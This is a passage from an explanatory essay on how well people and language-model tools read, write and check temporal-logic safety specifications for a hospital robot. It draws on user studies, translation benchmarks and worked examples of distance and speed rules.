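Readers had the most trouble with "until". Half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 confused it with its weak form, which the robot waiting at the broken fire door satisfies. Some people wrongly thought that the first condition must stop holding once the second begins.

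Many readers also assumed an "always" that was not there, taking a formula that applied only to the first moment as a permanent rule. A ward manager could likewise read "d ≥ 1.5 or v ≤ 0.5" as a rule for the robot's whole shift. People made the opposite mistake when writing formulas, and every question that asked for one received at least one answer with a missing "always".

A subtler error concerns "eventually". One question asked for a formula to say that a red light is on in exactly one state. One of the researchers answered:

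eventually (red and, from the next state, always not red)

This allows the light to go on and off many times before it goes off for good. The answer would be right if "eventually" referred to the first time the light is on, but it can refer to any later time the light is on. If a hospital used the same pattern to limit the robot to one pharmacy visit, the robot could make any number of visits, as long as there was a last one. Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper.

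The students all came from one course at one American university and were not supposed to use software that could test a formula's meaning. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues later surveyed other groups and again found mistakes, even among experts. Researchers have begun to build teaching aids in response. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated tutor, and *Tempus fugit* (2026) presents a computer game in which players have to read formulas to cast spells.

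### Queries that beginners understood

People with no training in logic can do well if the language is simple enough. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) presents a program that helps people explore how a trained AI agent behaves. In the experiments, the agent drove a simulated car on a motorway. The user chooses from menus how a video clip should start, how it should end, and what should change or stay the same in between. For example, the car might start in lane 1, end in lane 4 and stay behind another car throughout. The program turns these choices into a formula of linear temporal logic and looks for recorded clips that satisfy it.

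The researchers developed the menus through several pilot studies. When people could ask for clips in their own words, they made requests such as "The Frog takes time before jumping on a log" (from a test with another game). A program can't evaluate this request unless someone specifies how long the frog must wait. The menus remove such ambiguity by offering only conditions that the program can evaluate.

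For the main usability test, Amitai and colleagues recruited 40 people online and excluded two who finished unusually fast. After about ten minutes of training, participants answered six questions with four options each. In each question, they chose the query that matched a clip, the query that matched a description, or the description that matched a query. On all six questions, accuracy was above the 25% expected from guessing, and on four it was about 90%.

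In about 90% of the wrong answers, people either mixed up "behind" and "in front of" or didn't understand the condition on the middle of the clip and usually ignored it. That condition is the part of a query most like an STL rule, because it concerns what happens over time and not just at the start and end. With clips, the mistake does little harm because the user sees an unexpected video and can try again. A reviewer who ignored the same part of a safety rule might not discover the mistake until the robot was already operating in the corridor.

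The test was also easier than writing a query from scratch, because the right answer was always among the four options and participants could try out the program while they answered. In a second study, 13 graduate students looked for the event that made a faulty agent change its behaviour. The eight who used ASQ-IT did better than the five who watched clips selected by another program, but the groups are too small to show by how much.

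### One motion or every motion

The main difference between these studies is what people had to judge:

| Task | People | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Match a menu query with a clip or a description | 38 members of the public | about 90% on four of six questions |
| Put a short formula into English | 97 students and researchers | 76% to 85%, depending on the group |
| Decide whether a robot can obey a formula and lose, with two possible answers | 55 people, mostly novices | 62% to 67%, depending on the group |
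| The same kind of decision, with three possible answers | 62 people, mostly novices | 45% |

This ranking is only approximate, since the languages, the participants and the chances of guessing right all differ. But the tasks near the top concern one clip or the meaning of one short formula, while those at the bottom concern every motion that a formula allows.

A reviewer can judge one trace by going through it second by second, as in the tables for the corridor trace, but to judge a specification they have to search for the worst motion that satisfies it. A robot that can move in four directions or stand still has 5³⁰, or about 10²¹, possible paths of 30 steps. The reviewer can't check them all, so they have to work out from the formula and the map where a bad path might be.

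An experiment with another specification language, Z, recounted by Siu and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. Students recognised its symbols correctly 89% of the time, but correctly interpreted logical implications only 79% of the time and incomplete operations 63% of the time.

Siu and colleagues also reanalysed Greenman and colleagues' questions about whether a given trace satisfied a formula. People did better on these than in the capture-the-flag experiment. In one round, however, they were not right significantly more often than wrong about traces that violated the formula. This is consistent with the approval bias, but the evidence is weak because one of these rounds had only 11 participants.

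Which task matters more depends on when the hospital needs the check. Siu and colleagues argue that checking a whole specification is closer to practice, because an operator is more likely to review a robot's rules than to compare many traces with them. That is true before the robot is deployed. After a patient complains, the hospital has only one recorded run to judge, and a monitor can check that run against the specification.

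### How far the results apply

Both STL experiments used grids and opponents that never moved. A hospital corridor is more complicated and would probably make the task harder. The 2024 specifications also used only "always" and "eventually", so they couldn't reveal the mistakes with "until" that Greenman and colleagues found to be common.

On the other hand, the participants had no special knowledge of the games. A nurse knows that patients on crutches sway and that visitors stop without warning, and might notice dangers that a volunteer playing an unfamiliar game would miss. But according to Siu and colleagues, earlier research on Z found that when a specification referred to real things, readers tended to reason informally about those things rather than about what was written. A nurse who expects a robot to keep its distance might overlook that the formula stops requiring this after 30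 seconds.

Participants had a single session to learn the task. A correct answer earned them 67 cents in 2023 and two dollars in 2024, and a mistake harmed nobody. Reviewers who fear an accident might search harder for faults. But half of the specifications in 2023 were faulty, and a reviewer at work who has already approved fifty valid ones may stop expecting to find a fault.

Defenders of STL could also argue that people shouldn't do this work by hand. In both games, a program could have searched for a losing path, because "winning" has an exact definition. Hurley and colleagues acknowledge this and say they needed an exact goal so that each question had a right answer. But at the hospital, somebody would first have to define harm for the program, and people would then have to review that definition.

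A second reply is that neither experiment tested how well people predict a robot's behaviour from a reward function, a neural network or rules written in English from the start. STL could be hard to check and still be easier to check than any of these. Siu makes a similar concession in MIT News, saying that formal methods may make systems interpretable in a restricted, abstract sense, but "not for anything close to practical system validation".

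It is also possible that reviewers need years of practice. Siu and colleagues cite research on the Z notation in which experience with formal methods predicted accurate interpretation better than the type of training did. However, participants in the 2023 experiment who were familiar with formal methods still made many mistakes. A hospital could hire an experienced specialist, but ward staff and patients would then depend on that person to tell them what the robot may do.

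The defence that best fits the hospital is that people can dispute a rule without predicting everything it allows. A patient who thinks 1.5 m is too close needs to find that number and understand what it controls, which is much easier than searching for the worst permitted motion. Neither experiment tested this. Participants judged whether a specification guaranteed a goal the researchers had set, and were never asked whether a distance, speed or deadline was acceptable to them.

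## Tools that write formulas and help people check them

Ward staff state their rules in sentences, which language models can now translate into STL formulas. A nurse who has never written a formula could then dispute a number in one. But sentences often leave numbers out, and a translation program may fill them in without notifying anyone.

### From a sentence to a formula

Suppose a ward manager writes: "Whenever someone comes within five feet of the robot, it must slow to half a metre per second within one second and stay slow for a while." *ReasonSTL* translates such sentences in stages. A language model works out what the sentence requires, passes the calculations to small conventional programs and assembles the results into a formula. For this sentence, the stages might go as follows:

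1. The model splits the sentence into a trigger (someone comes within five feet), a response (slowing down), a deadline (one second) and a duration (a while). "Whenever" becomes "always".
2. It matches the trigger and the response to signals. A unit converter turns five feet into 1.524 m, so the trigger becomes d < 1.524. The response becomes v ≤ 0.5.
3. It turns the times into windows. "Within one second" becomes F[0,1]. "For a while" contains no number to convert, so the model puts in three seconds.
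4. A program checks that the signals exist, that every operator has the parts it needs and that no window ends before it begins.

The result is:

G(d ≥ 1.524 or F[0,1] G[0,3](v ≤ 0.5))

The formula would also pass the last check with 0.3 or 30 in place of the 3. Nothing in the formula shows that the model guessed the three seconds but the ward manager chose the one second.

The word "comes" is also ambiguous. It could mean the instant when a person crosses the five-foot line or the whole time they are nearer than that. If the model picks the instant, the robot has to slow down only once. GPT-5.4 often made this kind of mistake in the *ReasonSTL* experiments. For example, it read "surges past 75 amperes" as the moment of crossing, but the reference answer covered the whole time above 75. Such errors occurred in 30 of the 75 wrong formulas the researchers analysed.

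### How often the translations are right

STL-Bench, the test set for *ReasonSTL*, has 28,880 English and Chinese sentences, each paired with a formula. Nearly three quarters of the pairs require a calculation, such as converting feet to metres. The system is a small language model that runs on a single graphics processor. Its training rewarded correct intermediate calculations as well as correct formulas.

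The researchers first scored each answer by whether it matched the reference formula. They then had people judge 100 answers in each language by meaning. These are the shares of correct answers:

| System | English, matching | English, judged by people | Chinese, matching | Chinese, judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ReasonSTL* | 51% | 53% | 47% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 31% | 50% | 27% | 51% |
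| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26% | 53% | 27% | 49% |

The specialised system has a large lead when formulas are matched against a reference, but almost no lead when people judge the answers. Under matching, a formula is marked wrong if it uses "rotational_speed" for a signal named "rpm" in the reference, and a model trained on the benchmark has learned which name to use. The three systems also scored between 51% and 54% on about 200 sentences that people had written from scratch.

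Some of the errors resemble those people make. One sentence required an antenna's pitch to stay below 1.2 degrees during a 120-second manoeuvre and to fall below 0.5 degrees within 15 seconds whenever it exceeded 0.8 degrees. *ReasonSTL* left the second requirement outside the "always", so it applied only at the first instant.

Since many translations are wrong, a program could withhold the doubtful ones. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that does this for any translator. It turns each formula back into English and has a language model rate how well the English matches the instruction. It also requests five translations of the same instruction and counts how many agree. It combines the two results into a score for how suspicious the formula is, and accepts formulas that score below a cut-off. It sets the cut-off using instructions whose correct formulas are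 known.

The translator, GPT-5.2 with 20 examples in its prompt, got 48% of the formulas wrong. Even when its attempts agreed, 37.5% of the translations were wrong, so agreement was a weak sign of correctness. With a risk limit of 10%, the program accepted 34.7% of the STL translations.

The limit applies to accepted wrong formulas as a share of all instructions, including those the program withholds, so a hospital could easily mistake it for the error rate among accepted formulas. For example, if the program accepts about 35 formulas for every 100 instructions and 10 of them are wrong, then nearly three in ten accepted formulas are wrong. The limit also holds only on average, and only if the hospital's instructions resemble those used to set the cut-off.

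### Matching a reference and matching an intention

These scores measure agreement with a reference formula. For most of STL-Bench, a program produced that formula by filling in a template, and a language model then wrote a sentence to describe it. No ward manager or engineer had a requirement in mind for these examples, so their scores can't show whether a translation captures what a person wanted.

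The reference formulas also contain mistakes. One sentence requires a robot arm to stay within 5 cm of a target point, but its reference formula allows only 5 mm in each direction, so a correct translation would count as wrong. Matching can also be too lenient, because it accepts numbers that differ from the reference by up to 0.1. If this tolerance is absolute, a speed limit of 0.59 m/s matches a reference of 0.5 m/s.

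In the benchmark that Wang and colleagues used, 114 instructions appear with conflicting reference formulas, so any translation of one of these instructions disagrees with at least one reference. They also print an instruction that reads, in effect, "if A then B, and this must always hold for the first 3 to 12 time units". GPT-5.2's translation requires B to hold whenever A does between times 3 and 12. The reference requires B to hold from 3 to 12 time units after every instant at which A holds. GPT-5.2's translation fits the words at least as well, but it counted as an error.

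That benchmark uses placeholders like A and B for conditions throughout, so it doesn't test whether a model can choose a threshold such as 1.5 m. The threshold is the part of the slowing rule that a patient is most likely to dispute.

### Translating formulas back into English

The ward manager is a better source than any benchmark for what "a while" was supposed to mean, so a program could ask the manager. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026) describes a system that asks one question, without suggesting a value, if a sentence lacks a necessary number. After translating the sentence into a formula, the system restates the formula in English. The user either accepts the restatement or says what is wrong with it, in which case the system tries again, up to ten times.

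The program that writes the restatement receives only the formula. If it also received the ward manager's sentence, it might repeat her request and hide the error.

Ye and Yin tested the system on 500 requirements written by experts, 43 of which lacked information that a formula needs. The four strongest language models got between 81% and 89% right at the first attempt. With feedback, they produced formulas that an automated judge accepted for 98% to 99% of the requirements. Feedback raised a weaker model's score from 45% to 76%, but the smallest model's only from 6.8% to 7.8%.

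Accuracy depended on the content of the feedback. When a model received only a notice that its formula was wrong and a prompt to try again, accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for two strong models and 26 points lower for two weaker ones.

In these tests a program played the user. When a sentence lacked a number, the program could supply it immediately from the expert's corrected version. A real user, such as a ward manager, may never have thought about how long the robot should stay slow. It would be useful to make her decide by asking, but her first answer may be no more considered than the model's guess.

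Experts later checked 634 of the formulas that the judge had accepted and found 629 of them correct. But two of the six accepted examples in the paper look wrong as printed:

- **Hazard lights.** They must start flashing within half a second whenever the driver presses the switch or the car places an emergency call. The accepted formula has no "always", so it covers only a press or a call at time 0.
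- **A drone's altitude.** The drone must reach a band between 78 and 82 m within 40 seconds and stay there for five minutes. The first formula, F[0,40](in band and G[0,300] in band), was correct, but the simulated user rejected it. The system eventually accepted a formula that requires the drone to be outside the band *until* it enters and stays. No flight can satisfy this formula, because the paper's definition of "until" requires the first condition to still hold at the changeover.

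Ye and Yin chose these examples to illustrate how the system works, so we can't estimate an error rate from them. But the examples do show that a restatement, such as "Outside the band until it enters the band and stays there", can sound right when the formula is wrong.

In another case, the formula was right from the start, but the restatement turned "greater than" into "not equal to" ten times in a row, so the system never accepted the formula.

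Real users took part in another 280 sessions, in which seven models each translated the same 40 requirements. The users accepted a formula in 202 sessions, including 154 of the 160 with the four strongest models. This shows that people can use the system without reading symbols, but the study measured only acceptance, not how often the accepted formula was wrong.

That missing figure matters because careless approval ends the process early. Ye and Yin simulated this by making the judge accept wrong formulas at a rate of 10%. With the model that had reached 76%, acceptance rose to 92%, but only 62.5% of the requirements ended with a correct formula. With the strongest model they tested, the share of correct formulas fell only from 99.5% to 97.4%, because it gave the judge fewer wrong formulas to approve. In the capture-the-flag experiment, people approved faulty specifications far more often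 than the simulated judge did, and an English version didn't help them. However, their task of judging everything a specification allows is harder than comparing two sentences.

Another approach is to have the model explain its own formula. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, six models wrote 450 formulas for 15 requirements, each with a short explanation of how the words correspond to the symbols. Between 63% and 83% of first attempts were correct, depending on the model. The explanations helped the researchers with difficult formulas, but the study did not measure whether non-experts could use them to find mistakes. Because the model has seen the original requirement, its explanation may match the requirement even when the formula does not.

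The models did worst on a rule with exceptions, which only 17% of first attempts got right. A hospital version would be "staff may steer the robot by hand, except during a fire alarm". Many models wrote the equivalent of:

always (no fire alarm → manual steering allowed)

A robot that also allows manual steering during a fire alarm satisfies this formula, because the formula puts no condition on what happens during an alarm. An explanation that repeats the words "except during a fire alarm" would hide the problem.

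### Taking the numbers from examples

A third way to fill in "a while" is to measure what happens in practice. An engineer writes a template with letters in place of the unknown numbers:

G(d ≥ r or F[0,a] G[0,h](v ≤ s))

A program then looks for values of r, a, h and s that fit recordings of good behaviour.

*Video2STL* (September 2026) also generates the template. For each task with a robot arm, a vision-language model takes one video of a person doing the task and lists the events, using a fixed vocabulary such as "grasped" and "at goal". If something important doesn't fit the vocabulary, the model must report this instead of inventing a term. It then turns the list into several templates.

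The program sets the numbers in the formulas from the robot's own successful runs. For an upper limit, such as how far from the goal still counts as "at goal", it takes a high value from these runs, typically the 95th percentile. It sets time limits in a similar way. It fits the numbers on 70% of the runs, tests the formulas on the rest, and discards any formula that more than about one in ten of the test runs violate.

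The researchers used the formulas as rewards to train a simulated arm on four tasks. These are the average success rates:

| Reward | Succeeded at some point | Still successful at the end |
|---|---|---|
| *Video2STL* | 85.8% | 67.0% |
| Reward supplied with the simulator | 81.5% | 59.5% |
| Reward code written by a language model | 65.0% | 42.3% |

The averages hide a failure caused by one fitted number. In one task, the arm had to stand a tall, narrow peg on its end. The formula required the arm to let go of the peg and leave it standing. But the fitted limit for "upright" was 15.9 degrees from vertical, and the peg tips over at 11.8, so a peg that was already falling could count as upright. The arm stood the peg up at some point in 59% of runs, but the peg was still standing at the end in only 5%. The simulator's own test is less strict than the formula and accepts a peg that the gripper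 is still holding, so some of the recorded successes may have been pegs leaning in the gripper. In that case, the limit would fit the recordings but be too large for a peg that has to stand by itself.

*Video2STL* also trained a simulated four-legged robot from a video of a dog on a treadmill. The robot kept to every commanded speed up to 2.1 m/s with formulas from two of the three language models, but failed at every speed from 1.9 m/s upwards with formulas from the third. Most of the numbers in these formulas were preset, and the recordings served mainly to discard formulas that an expert controller violated. The results therefore support the templates but provide little evidence about fitted numbers.

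For the hospital, the choice of percentile is a safety decision. Suppose engineers record porters pushing trolleys past patients. Half of the porters pass at less than 0.7 m/s, and one in 20 passes at more than 1.3 m/s. If the engineers fit the speed limit s at the 95th percentile, the limit is 1.3 m/s. The robot may then go almost as fast as the least careful porters, and the caution of the others has no effect on the limit. The fastest porters may have been hurrying because the ward was short of staff, and nobody proposed 1.3 m/s as a rule.

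The fitted number also depends on which runs count as "successful". If a run counts whenever the linen arrives, the recordings will include runs that frightened patients. A fitted number is still a useful starting point for discussion. The engineers could tell the ward staff that some porters pass patients at 1.3 m/s and ask whether the robot should be allowed to do the same.

### Drawings and example runs

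Reviewers can also check a formula by looking at a drawing of it. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* recommends ltl2timeline, which draws linear temporal logic formulas as timelines for people without training in logic. An STL version would need a scale in seconds and would have to show where the formula allows a choice. For example, the slowing rule lets the three slow seconds begin at any instant within the first second, so a drawing that shows them beginning at exactly one second would make the rule look stricter than it is. There appears to be no published test of whether timelines help people check STL formulas.

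Reimann and colleagues built the STL Debugger, which generates example traces. From one such trace, they learned that their first definition of danger was too broad. That result is encouraging, but it comes from the tool's makers, not from an experiment with reviewers.

Another kind of example is an edge case, a motion that only just satisfies the rule. A program can find one by searching for a run with a small positive robustness. For the slowing rule, it might show the robot passing a patient at 1.2 m/s from 1.51 m away, which satisfies the rule by one centimetre. A patient on crutches can object to this motion, and so to the 1.5 m threshold, without knowing that the threshold exists. No published experiment appears to have tested such edge cases on reviewers of STL formulas.

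The closest evidence comes from the 2024 experiment, in which building example paths did not significantly improve participants' answers. But if a program finds the revealing path, the reviewer only has to judge one motion. Ye and Yin suggest adding example traces to their system as future work.

### Two runs that separate two rules

Suppose a translation program is unsure whether the hospital wants the immediate slowing rule or the delayed one:

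always (d ≥ 1.5 or v ≤ 0.5)

always (d ≥ 1.5 or F[0,2](v ≤ 0.5))

One of Ye and Yin's examples shows that the doubt is realistic. A car's parking planner had to become active within two seconds of the car reaching a parking zone. The language model first attached the two seconds to the outer "always", so the planner had to be active immediately, but only during the first two seconds of the run. The model moved the deadline to an inner "eventually" only after two corrections. On a nearly identical sentence with a three-second deadline, it repeated the mistake ten times.

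An engineer can use a program to find a run that satisfies one rule and violates the other. Any run that satisfies the immediate rule also satisfies the delayed one, because a robot that is slow now already meets the requirement to be slow at some instant within the next two seconds. The program therefore only has to search for a run that satisfies the delayed rule and violates the immediate one. To make the difference easy to see, it can look for the run in which the robot is fastest when it is closest to the person.

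Suppose a visitor stands still 1 m to one side of the robot's path. The robot drives at up to 1.2 m/s and can brake or accelerate at 1 m/s². The program would find a run like Run B in the table. Run A satisfies both rules in the same situation.

| Second | Run A: distance (m) | Run A: speed (m/s) | Run B: distance (m) | Run B: speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
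| 2 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 4.2 | 1.2 |

In run B, the robot is within 1.5 m of the visitor shortly after second 2, so it has until shortly after second 4 to slow down. By then it has already driven past. The engineer can turn both runs into short animations, or have the robot drive them in an empty corridor past a dummy, and ask the ward manager:

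*A visitor is standing beside the robot's path. In the first film, the robot slows down before it gets close and creeps past. In the second, it passes at full speed and slows down for a moment afterwards. The first way takes about two and a half seconds longer. Is the second way acceptable?*

If she says no, the hospital can reject the delayed rule, but it doesn't have to adopt the immediate one, which the robot can't obey at normal speed when somebody steps out of a side room. With a deadline of one second instead of two, the robot would slow to 0.5 m/s about 16 cm before it drew level with the visitor, and the engineer could show that run next.

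If she says yes, she has accepted only one of the motions that the delayed rule allows. The program can then search for a different kind of run, such as one in which the robot drives beside a walking patient for a minute and slows to 0.5 m/s for an instant every two seconds.
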